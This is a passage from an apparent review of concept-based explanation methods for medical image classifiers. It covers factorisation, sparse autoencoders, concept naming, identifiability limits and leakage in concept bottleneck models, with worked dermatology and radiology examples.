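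The example works because regions 1 and 2 each contain a single concept. If the data contained only regions 3 and 4, NMF could use (4, 3, 3) and (1, 6, 2.5) as its two directions and still fit the data perfectly. Factorisation therefore has trouble separating findings that nearly always occur together, as many dermoscopic findings do.

### Keeping the predictions intact

A factorisation can rebuild the activations accurately and still change the diagnosis. Suppose the true activations of region 3 were (4, 3, 3.2) and the factorisation rebuilt them as (4, 3, 3). The squared error is only 0.04. But if the rest of the classifier computes its melanoma score as 10 times the third activation minus 31, the score drops from 1 to −1, and the probability of melanoma falls from 0.73 to 0.27.

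Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, use this argument to criticise CRAFT and similar methods, which choose their concepts by reconstruction error alone. CRAFT does estimate afterwards how much each concept affects the output, by varying the amounts of the concepts, but by then the directions are fixed. FACE includes the predictions in the search for concepts. It minimises

½‖A − UV‖² + λ · KL(h(A) ‖ h(UV))

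where h is the rest of the classifier, which turns activations into class probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and equals 0 when they are identical. In the example above, the second term would penalise the drop from 0.73 to 0.27 heavily, so FACE would prefer concepts that fit the third activation more closely, even at the expense of the other two.

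Bhusal and colleagues compared FACE with CRAFT and an older factorisation method called ICE on everyday photographs. With a ResNet-34 classifier trained on ImageNet, ICE had the lowest reconstruction error (0.296) and the highest divergence between predictions (0.359). FACE had the highest reconstruction error (0.497) but the lowest divergence (0.220), and CRAFT was in between on both. On another dataset, the classifier recognised all the pictures of trains from the original activations and from FACE's reconstructions, but only 40% of them from CRAFT's.

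The KL term also limits how much reconstruction can change the class probabilities. The absolute differences between the probabilities before and after reconstruction add up to at most √(2 · KL). This bound is loose in practice, since at a divergence of 0.220 it is 0.66, and the largest possible total is 2.

FACE's term supports coverage because it makes the concepts together reproduce the classifier's output. It does not ensure that the output depends on each concept, so some of the 25 concepts in a typical run may barely affect it. Bhusal and colleagues tested this dependence separately by deleting the most important concepts. On ImageNet, accuracy fell faster with FACE's concepts than with CRAFT's (scores of 0.891 and 0.752, where higher means a steeper fall).

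Applying these results to medicine requires caution. The comparison used no medical images, and it included only images that the classifier got right, the restriction that Fel and colleagues had warned against. Nobody has tested whether people find FACE's concepts easier or harder to understand. For the class "gray hair", CRAFT's top concept was hair, while FACE's was facial features. Bhusal and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier relies on the face. They may well be right, but a user who saw only the two sets of image crops would probably trust CRAFT more.

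### Sparse autoencoders

CRAFT and FACE usually extract 25 concepts per class. An SAE learns hundreds or thousands of candidate concepts for all images at once. Haque, Sultan and colleagues (2026), in *MedConcept*, trained one on the activations of Merlin, a VLM for abdominal CT. For a scan with activations a, the encoder computes the activity of each of the SAE's units, and the decoder rebuilds the activations from them:

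z = ReLU(Wₑa + bₑ)

â = W_d z + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The activities z correspond to a row of U in the factorisation, and the columns of W_d are the concept directions. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ|

The sum penalises activity, so the SAE learns to rebuild each scan from only a few active units. Haque and colleagues used twice as many units as activations.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes a layer's activations with a longer list of numbers. The usual reason given is that a network has more patterns to represent than it has activations, so it reuses each activation for several patterns. Suppose a layer with only two activations represents an atypical pigment network along (1, 0), a blue-white veil along (0, 1) and streaks along (0.6, 0.8). Each activation then responds to two of the findings. An SAE with three units can have one unit for each direction.

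If a lesion produces the activations (0.6, 0.8), the SAE could rebuild them exactly from 0.6 of the network and 0.8 of the veil, with a total activity of 1.4, or from streaks alone, with a total of 1. The penalty favours streaks because their total is lower. This is a sensible choice if most lesions show few findings, because two findings will rarely occur in exactly the proportions that match a third. But if this lesion does have a network and a veil, the SAE has replaced them with a finding that is absent. Sparsity helps to separate mixed signals only to the extent that the real patterns are sparse.

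Some SAEs limit the number of active units directly. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on CT and MRI slices and kept only the strongest activities in each batch of images. This fixes the average number of active units but lets a complicated slice have more than a simple one. One of their SAEs had 8,192 units, with about 160 active per image.

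Adding more units can make the concepts worse. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, describe three ways this happens, all because the SAE finds a solution with fewer active units. They worked with language models, but each problem has an obvious counterpart in a chest radiograph:

- Splitting replaces a general concept with specific ones. The SAE might have units for small, large and loculated effusions, but none for "pleural effusion".
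- Absorption leaves gaps in a general concept. A unit for effusions might stay silent for small left-sided ones because another unit already represents those. In the original example, a unit for female names does not respond to "Lily".
- Composition merges concepts that often occur together, such as an effusion and an enlarged heart, into one unit.

Absorption seems the most dangerous of these for a clinician. A unit that responds to nearly every effusion will be labeled "pleural effusion", and when it doesn't respond to a particular radiograph, that will look like evidence that there is no effusion.

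Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian nesting dolls, reduce these problems by training several dictionaries inside one another. The largest SAE of Wesp and colleagues had to rebuild the activations from its first 128 units alone, then from the first 512, the first 2,048 and finally all 8,192. If âₘ is the reconstruction from the first m units, the loss is the sum (or average) over these sizes of

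‖a − âₘ‖²

At the smallest size, only the first 128 units are used, so they have to represent broad patterns that many images share. Later units can add detail but are less likely to replace the general ones in cases those already cover. This appears to work as intended on medical images. With activations from the biomedical model BiomedParse, the typical unit in the smallest dictionary was active in about 40,000 images, and the typical unit added at the last stage was active in about 1,200.

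Bussmann and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data where they knew the true concepts. In an ordinary SAE, the general unit was inactive whenever a more specific one was active, but in the nested version it stayed active. The nested version's reconstructions were slightly less accurate. Researchers have since used nested SAEs for a radiology model in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) and for imaging, reports and laboratory results together in *Glyph* (2026). *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nested SAEs still have some of the problems of ordinary ones.

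### What the extraction guarantees

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) shows that clustering, factorisation and SAEs all solve A ≈ UV under different restrictions. In K-means, each row of U has a single 1 and is otherwise zero. NMF allows any non-negative entries in U, and an SAE computes U with an encoder and keeps most of its entries at zero.

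The restrictions involve a trade-off between reconstruction accuracy and consistency. For a ResNet50 classifier, K-means had a higher relative reconstruction error than NMF (0.66 compared with 0.57). But its concepts were more consistent when Fel and colleagues repeated the extraction on different subsets of the images, with an instability score of 0.08 compared with 0.14.

All these methods guarantee by construction that a discovered pattern exists in the activations, meaning that it helps to rebuild them for the images in question. This guarantee is limited. K-means returns 25 groups from any large enough collection of segments, even if the segments have no natural groups. Wesp and colleagues found that an SAE could often rebuild the activations of an untrained network reasonably well, even though such a network has learned nothing about anatomy.

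The fit does not establish that a pattern corresponds to a single clinical finding, since the pattern could equally reflect a brand of camera or combine two findings. *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (2025), which uses a sparse autoencoder on tissue slides, states that its training loss does not guarantee interpretable concepts. The number of units and the strength of the penalty came from preliminary experiments, in which one setting gave concepts that looked sparse and interpretable enough.

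The fit also does not show that the diagnosis depends on the pattern. TCAV scores and deletion tests can test for this dependence, but they are separate steps, and even FACE links the concepts to the output only as a group.

### Giving a pattern a name

The extraction produces numbered directions, which must be described in words for a clinician. The most direct way to do this is to show an expert the images or crops that score highest for a direction and ask what they have in common. People do not always agree on the answer, even for everyday objects. When Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to describe ACE's groups in one word, on average 56% chose the most common word or a synonym. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". In medicine, one expert might write "ulcer" where another writes "inflammation".

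The highest-scoring images can also mislead, because they show only what produces the strongest response. A unit may respond strongly to severe inflammation and weakly to food debris, and someone who looks only at the top 20 images will miss the response to debris.

A VLM can describe a unit's concept in place of the expert. Wesp and colleagues took the 20 images that activated a unit most, picked the five that differed most from one another, and prompted the medical VLM MedGemma to describe the concept they shared. Choosing dissimilar images makes it less likely that the description fits only one patient's scan. But MedGemma also received the type of scan, the anatomy and the patient's demographic details, so a description that mentions an elderly patient may come from those details even if the unit doesn't respond to age.

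In *Concepts from Representations* (2026), a language model also scores the candidate names and removes those that describe shortcuts, such as the background. This makes sense for a new classifier that should not use the background. But if the method were used to explain an existing melanoma classifier that relies on the ruler, it would remove the ruler from the list of concepts, and the classifier would still rely on it just as much.

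The cheapest procedure picks a name from a fixed vocabulary. Haque and colleagues collected anatomical and pathological terms from the Unified Medical Language System, a large medical thesaurus, and used ChatGPT to add synonyms. Merlin's text encoder turns each phrase into a list of numbers e, which they compare with the direction w of an SAE unit by cosine similarity:

similarity = (w · e) / (‖w‖ ‖e‖)

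The similarity lies between −1 and 1, and the unit gets the phrase with the highest value as its name. Suppose a unit responds to the edge of the scanner table, and its similarity is 0.12 with "ascites" (fluid in the abdomen), 0.07 with "enlarged spleen" and −0.03 with "renal cyst". The unit gets the name "ascites". The procedure always returns a name, even if every value is negative, and a vocabulary of anatomy and disease makes that name sound clinical even when no phrase fits.

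Requiring a minimum similarity would let some units stay unnamed, and adding phrases such as "scanner table" or "motion blur" would give others a better match. Neither change would prove that the chosen phrase is correct. Haque and colleagues acknowledge that their vocabulary cannot include every finding and that any mismatch between images and text in Merlin carries over to the names. They set the number of units equal to the number of phrases so that each unit would match exactly one concept. However, the method names each unit independently, so several units can get the same name while other phrases go unused.

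A method can also avoid naming concepts as a separate step. In *S²COPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Mao, 2026), a VLM proposes concepts in words from unlabelled images and learns to prefer those that describe an image well and distinguish it from others. On medical images, the resulting concepts revealed misleading visual cues. However, the concepts describe the images, and an existing classifier may not represent them.

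### A case from capsule endoscopy

An early medical study shows how much can depend on the person who selects the patterns. In *Concept-based reasoning in medical imaging*, Vats, Pedersen and Mohammed (2023) used images from swallowed camera capsules, which are plentiful but rarely labelled. They trained an image generator on 200,000 unlabelled images and extracted 512 directions from its internal representation. A gastroenterologist with 28 years of experience looked at images for each direction and decided what it showed.

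Five of the concepts related to disease: mild inflammation, severe inflammation, changes in the blood vessels, ulcers and polyps. Others reflected the part of the bowel, debris, intestinal fluid or the type of capsule. The gastroenterologist, not the mathematics, separated these two groups, and Vats and colleagues left the non-pathological concepts out of the list they used for explanations.

To explain why a classifier had called an image abnormal, a second network mapped the image into the generator's representation and retrieved the most similar concept on the list. This method has the same weakness as nearest-phrase naming, because it returns a disease concept for every abnormal image. If the classifier had reacted to debris or to a particular capsule, the explanation might have been "ulcer", since debris was no longer on the list. The second network's training also assumed that each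 image has only one relevant concept, although a patient can have an ulcer and inflammation at once.

The larger problem is that the concepts came from the generator, not the classifier. They existed in the generator's representation and an expert recognised them, which is more than has been shown in many later studies. But the retrieved concept was the same whatever the classifier had computed internally, so it was closer to a separate interpretation of the image than to an explanation of the classifier's prediction.

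### Building a classifier on discovered concepts

An unsupervised CBM makes the diagnosis depend on the discovered concepts by design. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, keep the part of a trained network that produces the activations and replace the final classifier. They extract concepts with CRAFT and score a new image on each one by the cosine similarity between its activations and the concept's direction. A selection step subtracts a learned offset from each score, keeps the k highest and sets the rest to zero. A linear classifier then computes the output:

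class scores = W · TopK(s − o) + b

where s holds the similarities and o the offsets. The output is a weighted sum of a few concepts, so a user can see how much each of them contributed.

Without the selection step, all 3,000 concepts in the ImageNet model affected every prediction, because similarities are almost never exactly zero. With it, an average of 42 concepts affected each prediction. Accuracy was 79.3% on ImageNet, compared with 80.9% for the original network, and 75.0% on bird photographs, compared with 76.7%. In a user study, participants strongly preferred these explanations to those of a label-free CBM, which takes its concept names from a language model and whose explanations often included concepts that were not in the picture.

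High accuracy does not show that the concepts are meaningful. Schrodi and colleagues replaced the discovered concepts with random directions, and the model was still accurate when it could use many of them. This is a form of leakage, because many random directions preserve most of the information in the activations. When the model could use only a few, accuracy dropped quickly with random directions but stayed high with discovered concepts. Limiting the number of active concepts therefore shortens the explanation and also makes accuracy depend more on which concepts the model uses.

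Individual concepts were also tested to see whether they respond to what they appear to show. One concept seemed to represent a saw blade. Removing the blade from a picture lowered the similarity from about 0.5 to 0.25, so the blade mattered, but something else in the picture still produced half of the score.

As in a strict CBM with labels, use and coverage hold for the scores, but not for the network that the hospital already runs, whose original final layer may weigh the same activations differently. The scores also have no names, so a clinician who wants to overwrite concept 1985 must first find out what it represents. Schrodi and colleagues tried to automate this step with GPT-4o. The descriptions were good overall, but many were poor, especially for abstract concepts, and had to be corrected or written by hand.

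That work may be more manageable in medicine. The ImageNet model had three concepts for each of its 1,000 classes. At the same ratio, a classifier for the seven diagnoses in HAM10000 would have 21. Even with ten times as many, a dermatologist could look through them in a day or two, far less time than labelling every image would take.

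## What can be proved with and without labels

A dermatologist can correctly name a discovered concept only if it corresponds to one finding, not a blend of several. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that images alone cannot guarantee that a concept corresponds to a single finding.

*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) explains a theorem about factors, the underlying quantities that differ from one image to the next, such as the position of an object. The theorem assumes that the factors are statistically independent and that together they generate the image. Without further assumptions about both the data and the model, a method that receives only the images cannot determine which set of factors produced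 them, even with an unlimited number of images.

### Two descriptions of the same lesions

Two skin findings are enough to show the idea of the proof. Suppose that the strength of the pigment network, n, and the strength of the blue-white veil, b, are independent, and that each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Now define two mixtures:

p = (n + b)/√2

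q = (n − b)/√2

On a plot with n on one axis and b on the other, p and q are the same pair of axes turned by 45 degrees. The joint density of n and b is

(1/2π) · exp(−(n² + b²)/2)

Since n² + b² = p² + q², p and q have the same joint density as n and b. The cloud of lesions is round, so rotating it doesn't change its shape. The mixtures p and q are therefore also independent standard normal factors.

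If one process generates a lesion from n and b, another can generate the same lesion from the mixtures p and q by first converting them back to n and b. Both processes produce the same images equally often, so we cannot tell from images which pair is the real one. A lesion with n = 1 and b = 1 has p = 1.41 and q = 0. Changing only the veil, to b = −1, gives p = 0 and q = 1.41. Both mixtures change, so a method that separates n from b has failed to separate p from q.

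A dermatologist would readily choose the veil over "network plus veil", because only the veil is in the textbooks. An annotation-free method lacks this preference, which comes from medical training. If the method returned p, the top-scoring images would show both findings, and an expert might well name the concept "veil". That name would pass a lenient test, since p in this example separates lesions with an above-average veil from the rest with an AUC of 5/6, or about 0.83.

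The argument is easiest with normal distributions, but it also works for others, because one can convert each factor to a normal distribution, rotate, and convert back. Locatello and colleagues prove that any two or more independent factors with a probability density have infinitely many such alternatives, in which changing one true factor changes every alternative factor. Clinical findings are usually dependent, and the proof does not cover dependent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for them.

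They also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven collections of simple images, such as geometric shapes and toy cars. How well a model separated the factors depended more on the random seed and settings than on the method. They could not find a way to pick out the good models without labels. Settings that had worked on one collection beat a random choice on another only 59.3% of the time, according to the *Commentary*.

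### Recovery from geometry

The theorem rules out recovery without assumptions, so replies to it are useful only if they state their assumptions. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) proves that images determine the factors under two main conditions.

One condition is about how factors act on the image. A small change in one factor changes each pixel x by some amount, and the list of these changes is a direction in the space of all images. The directions of any two factors zᵢ and zⱼ must be at right angles, for every image:

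(∂x/∂zᵢ) · (∂x/∂zⱼ) = 0

An additional technical condition is that changing several factors together has no effect that doesn't appear when they are changed one at a time. The other main condition is that each factor has a bounded range and every combination of values can occur, though the factors may be correlated. If all these conditions hold, the images determine the factors except for their order and a possible stretching or flipping of each factor's scale.

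Neither main condition would be enough without the other. *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two independent factors, each ranging from −1 to 1, that fill a square evenly, so every combination occurs. A disc in the middle of the square is swirled, turning each point by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre. In the paper's illustration, a point about 0.46 from the centre makes a quarter turn, which swaps the two factors and reverses the sign of one, while points near the corners stay put. The square is still evenly filled after the swirl. This example was a counterexample to a theorem by Wang and Jordan, who then added an assumption. The orthogonality condition excludes the swirl because the swirl skews the directions.

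Requiring only right angles is also too weak. Simon and colleagues give the example of a ball on a rectangular field. Its position can be described by two coordinates along the sides, or by a distance and a compass direction from the centre, and in both descriptions the coordinate lines cross at right angles everywhere. But the largest distances occur only towards the corners, so some combinations of distance and direction are impossible. Only the coordinates along the sides have right angles and also allow every combination of values.

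Simon and colleagues tested the theory by training 720 models on artificial data with three, six or nine factors. Models without the orthogonality constraint fit the data well but failed to recover the factors. Models with the constraint often recovered them almost perfectly, and did about as well with dependent factors as with independent ones. The data were built to meet the theory's conditions. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing the constraint efficiently on large images is an open problem.

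### Do clinical findings meet the conditions?

Findings in different parts of an image meet the orthogonality condition automatically. If a nodule in the right lung grows, the pixels of an effusion in the left lung don't change, so every product in the sum is zero. Findings that overlap can fail the condition. For example, an effusion and a consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus) can both whiten the base of the same lung. If slightly more effusion brightens four pixels by 3, 3, 1 and 0, and slightly more consolidation brightens them by 0, 2, 2 and 1, the products add up to 8 instead of zero, so the theorem doesn't apply to these two findings.

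Simon and colleagues would not accept this as a counterexample, because they treat orthogonality as part of the definition of a concept, not as a property to verify in a dataset. This is consistent, but their definition differs from the one radiologists use. Effusion and consolidation have different causes and treatments wherever they appear, so radiologists distinguish them even when they overlap.

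The theorem also assumes that the factors completely determine the image, so anatomy, exposure and the make of the camera would have to be factors alongside the findings and meet the same conditions.

The condition on combinations is even harder to meet. Correlation between findings doesn't violate it, because if one finding accompanies another in 90% of cases, the other 10% supply the missing combination. The condition fails when one finding strictly implies or excludes another. A lesion cannot have an atypical pigment network without having a pigment network, and a mass with a smooth, well-defined margin all the way round cannot also be spiculated. *Learning Disentangled Representations in the Imaging Domain* (Liu, Sanchez et al., 2022) gives an anatomical example: removing the heart also removes its atria and ventricles. Recoding can fix some of these cases, for instance by making "no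 network, typical network, atypical network" a single factor, but someone with medical knowledge has to do it.

A dataset may lack some combinations of findings even if they are medically possible. Seven yes-or-no findings have 128 combinations, and PH2 has 200 images. The 15 findings in the breast ultrasound vocabulary have 32,768 combinations. Liu and colleagues consider it unrealistic to cover every combination. Simon and colleagues say their condition describes what can occur in principle and concede that a real dataset may fall short of it. They write that if two factors never vary separately in the data, nobody can identify them as separate without further supervision.

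### Sorting images instead of labelling them

Extra data can take the place of geometric conditions. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, assume that each concept is a direction a in some hidden description z of the image, and that researchers have one ordinary collection of images plus several that someone filtered for particular concepts. The filter is allowed to be imprecise. In a collection filtered for a veil strength of t, each image has a weight proportional to

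exp(−(t − a · z)² / 2σ²)

With t = 2 and σ = 1, a lesion with a veil strength of 2 has a weight of 1. The weight falls to 0.61 at a strength of 1 and to 0.14 at a strength of 0.

In the 45-degree example, the original cloud of lesions was round, and filtering breaks that symmetry. In the filtered collection, the average veil strength rises from 0 to 1 and its variance falls from 1 to 0.5, while the network's distribution does not change. The cloud has shifted and narrowed along the veil's axis, so comparing the two collections reveals that axis.

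Under the theorem, recovering n concepts typically requires n + 1 filtered collections plus the ordinary one. Five concepts would therefore require seven collections, regardless of how many other factors affect the images. The filtering must be varied enough, and for any two concepts, some collection must be filtered for one but not the other. The scores are recovered only up to linear changes, so the order of the concepts and the scale and zero point of their scores remain unknown. On artificial data with two to four concepts, the average correlation between recovered and true scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.98. The paper's other experiments used a language model, so it doesn't test the method on medical data.

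Whether this counts as working without labels depends on who does the filtering. A dermatologist who collects images of lesions with a strong veil makes the same judgement as one who writes "veil: present" next to each image, and so does a TCAV user who collects example images of the veil.

The theorem's advantage over ordinary labels is that the algorithm doesn't need to know what each collection was filtered for. A hospital might therefore try collections that already differ, such as those from separate clinics, but the recovered concepts could then be unnamed differences in the clinics' cameras and in how sick their patients are. To get a score that can be identified as measuring the veil, somebody has to select images for the veil and record having done so. That record is a concept label for a whole group of images, which takes less work than labeling each image.

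### Factors of the image and workings of the model

The impossibility theorem is about recovering what generated the images. An explanation of a trained classifier instead describes what the network computes, which researchers can study directly by reading any activation, changing it and observing the output.

Suppose that a classifier's melanoma score is 2n + 2b. In terms of the mixtures, the same score is 2.83p, with no contribution from q. An annotation-free method that reports a single concept, "network plus veil", describes this classifier exactly, and so does a list with the network and the veil as two equally important concepts. Both lists have full coverage, but the classifier uses one concept under the first list and two under the second. Any claim about which concepts a model uses is therefore relative to a list of concepts.

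The theorem therefore doesn't refute annotation-free methods as descriptions of a model, but it does undermine the step from "this pattern exists in the model" to "this pattern is a clinical finding". The diagnosis labels used to train the classifier don't justify that step either. If the risk of melanoma depended only on the sum of n and b, the network could fit those labels without representing n and b separately.

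In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) work out when the two targets coincide, meaning that directions in a trained network's activations match the factors of the image. They assume that the activations are a linear, reversible transformation of the factors. The classifier above would violate this assumption at a layer that keeps only the sum, because the sum doesn't determine the two numbers.

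Given the premise, two classical methods can recover the factors under further conditions. Principal component analysis requires factors that are uncorrelated, have unequal variances and lie at right angles in the activations. Independent component analysis allows any angles but requires independent factors, of which at most one is normally distributed. For correlated factors, Leemann and colleagues add two methods, which assume that small changes in different factors affect separate pixels or act in orthogonal directions. In their experiments, these methods matched the known factors up to 29% better than competing methods. The proofs do not cover the clustering, non-negative factorisation and sparse autoencoders that most medical studies use.

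### What labels leave undecided

Labels can be used to tell the veil from the mixture, because a dermatologist who records the veil is not recording p. A few labels may be enough to name concepts that a method has already separated. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) illustrates this with a model that reads handwritten digits. If the model's only errors are consistent swaps between digits, such as always answering 8 for a 4, matching its answers to labels afterwards corrects them. But if it gives the same answer for two different digits, renaming its answers cannot separate those digits.

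Training on labels from the start avoids that problem only where the labelled images cover the cases. Suppose a training set of 500 lesions has these counts:

| | Veil | No veil |
|---|---|---|
| Atypical network | 60 | 90 |
| No atypical network | 0 | 350 |

A detector trained on the veil labels could learn to respond to the veil, or only to the veil and the network together. Both rules are right on all 500 images, because they disagree only on lesions with a veil but no network, and that cell is empty. The labels do rule out a detector that responds to the network alone, since it would get the 90 lesions in the top right wrong.

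If those 90 lesions were missing too, the two findings would always occur together. Four rules would then fit every label: veil, network, both, and either. The label columns for the veil and the network would be identical, so they could not show which finding a detector responds to. Each additional empty cell doubles the number of rules that fit. The rule the model learns depends on its architecture and training, so we would again need the kind of assumption that labels were supposed to replace.

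Labels taken from a table of typical findings per disease can create this situation artificially. The labels for the network and the veil then always agree, so the images that show only one of them, which could have helped tell the two findings apart, are labelled wrongly.

A larger collection from the same source has the same gap, and so does a test set held back from it. The detector that needs both findings would have a perfect AUC on that test set. At a clinic with 40 lesions that have a veil but no atypical network, it would miss all 40. A nearly empty cell causes almost the same problem. If two of the 350 lesions in the bottom right had a veil, the wrong rule would still be correct on 99.6% of the training images, so training would do little to correct it.

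The remedy is to look for images that fill the cell and report the detector's accuracy on them separately. Forty such lesions would be more useful for telling the two rules apart than thousands of typical ones. If the combination is medically impossible, no such images exist, and the two rules agree on every real patient. The difference between them can still matter in a CBM, because a clinician can set one score to 1 and the other to 0 even though no training image shows what the diagnosis should then be.

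## Experiments on whether labelled concepts mean what their names say

Even when concept labels are correct and plentiful, a model's concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts they name. Suppose two patients, one with a benign mole and one with melanoma, both lack a blue-white veil. A CBM gives the veil a score of 0.10 for the patient with the mole and 0.30 for the patient with melanoma. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, it correctly classifies the veil as absent in both. But its final layer receives the scores themselves, so it can learn to associate 0.30 with melanoma.

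This is leakage, meaning that the score contains information beyond whether the veil is present, and the model can use that information in the diagnosis. One pair of patients would not prove leakage, because the model may just have been less certain about the second lesion. But if the same gap appeared in hundreds of patients, a dermatologist would read a veil score of 0.30 as "probably no veil" without knowing that it had produced the melanoma prediction. If she then correctly changed the score to 0 because there was no veil, the diagnosis could become wrong.

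### Two ways to measure leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare how much a concept's score reveals about the diagnosis with how much its label reveals. Write y for the diagnosis, c for the label and ĉ for the score. The entropy H(y) measures how uncertain the diagnosis is, and the mutual information I(c; y) measures how much of that uncertainty disappears once c is known. The concepts-task leakage (CTL) of a concept is

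CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

Take 100 lesions, half of them melanomas, with these scores for the veil:

| Veil | Score | Melanomas | Benign lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 0.90 | 30 | 10 |
| Absent | 0.30 | 20 | 0 |
| Absent | 0.10 | 0 | 40 |

Knowing whether the veil is present removes 12.5% of the uncertainty about the diagnosis. Knowing the score removes 67.5%, because every lesion that scores 0.30 is a melanoma and every lesion that scores 0.10 is benign. The CTL is the difference, 0.55, even though the model is right about the veil in all 100 lesions.

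Parisini and colleagues also define interconcept leakage (ICL), which makes the same kind of comparison between two concepts. It is positive if the scores for the veil and the pigment network share more information with each other than the labels for the two concepts do.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, ask instead what the scores add for someone who already knows all the true labels:

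leakage = I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Researchers estimate leakage by training one classifier to predict the diagnosis from the concept labels and another to predict it from both the labels and the concept scores. Leakage is the amount by which adding the scores reduces log loss.

With a single concept, as in the table, this also gives 0.55. The two measures can differ when there are several concepts. Suppose the veil's score also reflects the pigment network, another listed concept. The veil's CTL goes up because the pigment network helps to predict melanoma, but the measure of Makonnen and colleagues does not, because the pigment network's own label already supplies that information. The CTL can also miss leakage in a badly predicted concept, since the information the score has lost about the veil may cancel out the information it has gained about the diagnosis. Both measures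 need the true concept labels, so neither can check a model when no images have been labelled with concepts.

Makonnen and colleagues tested their measure on artificial data with known amounts of leakage. In nearly all settings, the estimates fell as the true leakage fell. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for a quantity of information, and the researchers attribute this to noise in the smallest setting. Their smallest dataset had 500 observations, more than twice the number of images in PH2.

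### Does measured leakage predict what corrections do?

Parisini and colleagues compared their scores with how much leakage harms interventions. To measure that harm, they replaced all of a model's concept scores with the true values and recorded how far its accuracy fell short of a final layer trained on true values from the start. In one example, two models trained on artificial pictures of coloured shapes both predicted every concept and class correctly. With the true concept values inserted, one was still perfect, while the other's accuracy was 67 percentage points lower. The second model had been trained with one-tenth as much weight on the concept labels.

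Across eight datasets, the CTL's correlation with this gap ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, and the ICL's from 0.41 to 0.86. An older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, did worse on most of them. All three did worst on HAM10000, the only medical dataset, where the correlations were 0.49 for the CTL, 0.41 for the ICL and −0.06 for the Oracle Impurity Score. A correlation of 0.49 accounts for about a quarter of the variation between models, so a low CTL on skin images is weak evidence that corrections will work.

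The concept labels behind the HAM10000 result may also be a problem. Parisini and colleagues used 18 labels per image, and a final layer trained on those labels alone separated benign from malignant lesions with 99.9% accuracy. Dermatologists often disagree about such findings, so labels that predict the diagnosis this well may partly derive from it, for instance through a table of typical findings per disease. If so, the experiment is weaker evidence about findings that someone has read from each image.

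Parisini and colleagues also looked for the causes of leakage. Putting more weight on the concept labels during training reduced it but never to zero, and too much weight made the models learn the task poorly. Leakage was higher when the scores could take any value instead of only values between 0 and 1. Removing concepts from the list increased it in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a linear final layer increased it in seven of nine comparisons where the true rule was not linear. The last result is a problem for medicine because developers often choose a linear layer so that doctors can read its weights. If melanoma risk depends on a combination of findings that a weighted sum cannot express, the model may store that combination in the scores, and doctors would then be reading weights for scores that no longer mean what their names say.

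Rounding every concept score to 0 or 1, and training the final layer separately on true labels, removes most of the opportunity for leakage. Parisini and colleagues treat such models as free of leakage by definition, and their leakage scores for these models were close to zero. Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work that still found leakage with rounded scores, though it was weaker. Rounding also prevents the diagnosis from using anything missing from the concept list, and researchers disagree about whether the reduction in leakage justifies this limitation.

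### The case for letting information through

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that incomplete concept lists are normal, partly because nobody knows in advance every finding that will matter. A model limited to an incomplete list has to be less accurate than the images allow. If doctors will not accept a large loss of accuracy, information from outside the list has to reach the diagnosis, and the practical question is how to control it.

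Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign under two conditions. The extra information must make up for what the listed concepts lack, and the information about each listed concept must stay in a part of the model that an intervention overwrites. Training adds a further loss, which is the error in the diagnosis when every concept score is replaced by its label and the model's other internal values are left unchanged. This encourages the final layer to read the concepts from the places where a user would correct them.

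The main experiment used photographs of 200 bird species and only 22 of the 112 available concepts. One model had 22 labelled units and 500 unlabelled ones, which could encode any information. The comparison model was a CBM with only the 22 labelled units, trained independently so that it could leak very little.

| | 22 labelled and 500 unlabelled units | 22 labelled units |
|---|---|---|
| Average AUC for the concepts | 93.65% | 93.90% |
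| Accuracy for the species | 73.3% | 47.6% |

The larger model also became more accurate when given correct concept values. Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the two models' five largest final-layer weights for each species. On average, the models shared 4.31 of the five, while two training runs of the small CBM shared 4.45. Without the additional loss, the models shared only 2.01. By the usual measures, the model with 500 unlabelled units was no less interpretable than the CBM, and Espinosa Zarlenga asks on what grounds anyone would call it less interpretable.

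One possible answer is that these measures do not test coverage. Suppose a species has five concepts with weights of 2 and 500 unlabelled units with weights of 0.05. If every concept and unit has a value of 1, the concepts contribute 10 to the score and the unlabelled units contribute 25, although none of those units is among the top five. In the experiment, the larger model was more accurate after several corrections than the small CBM was with all 22 concepts correct, so the unlabelled units must have supplied information that the 22 concepts don't contain.

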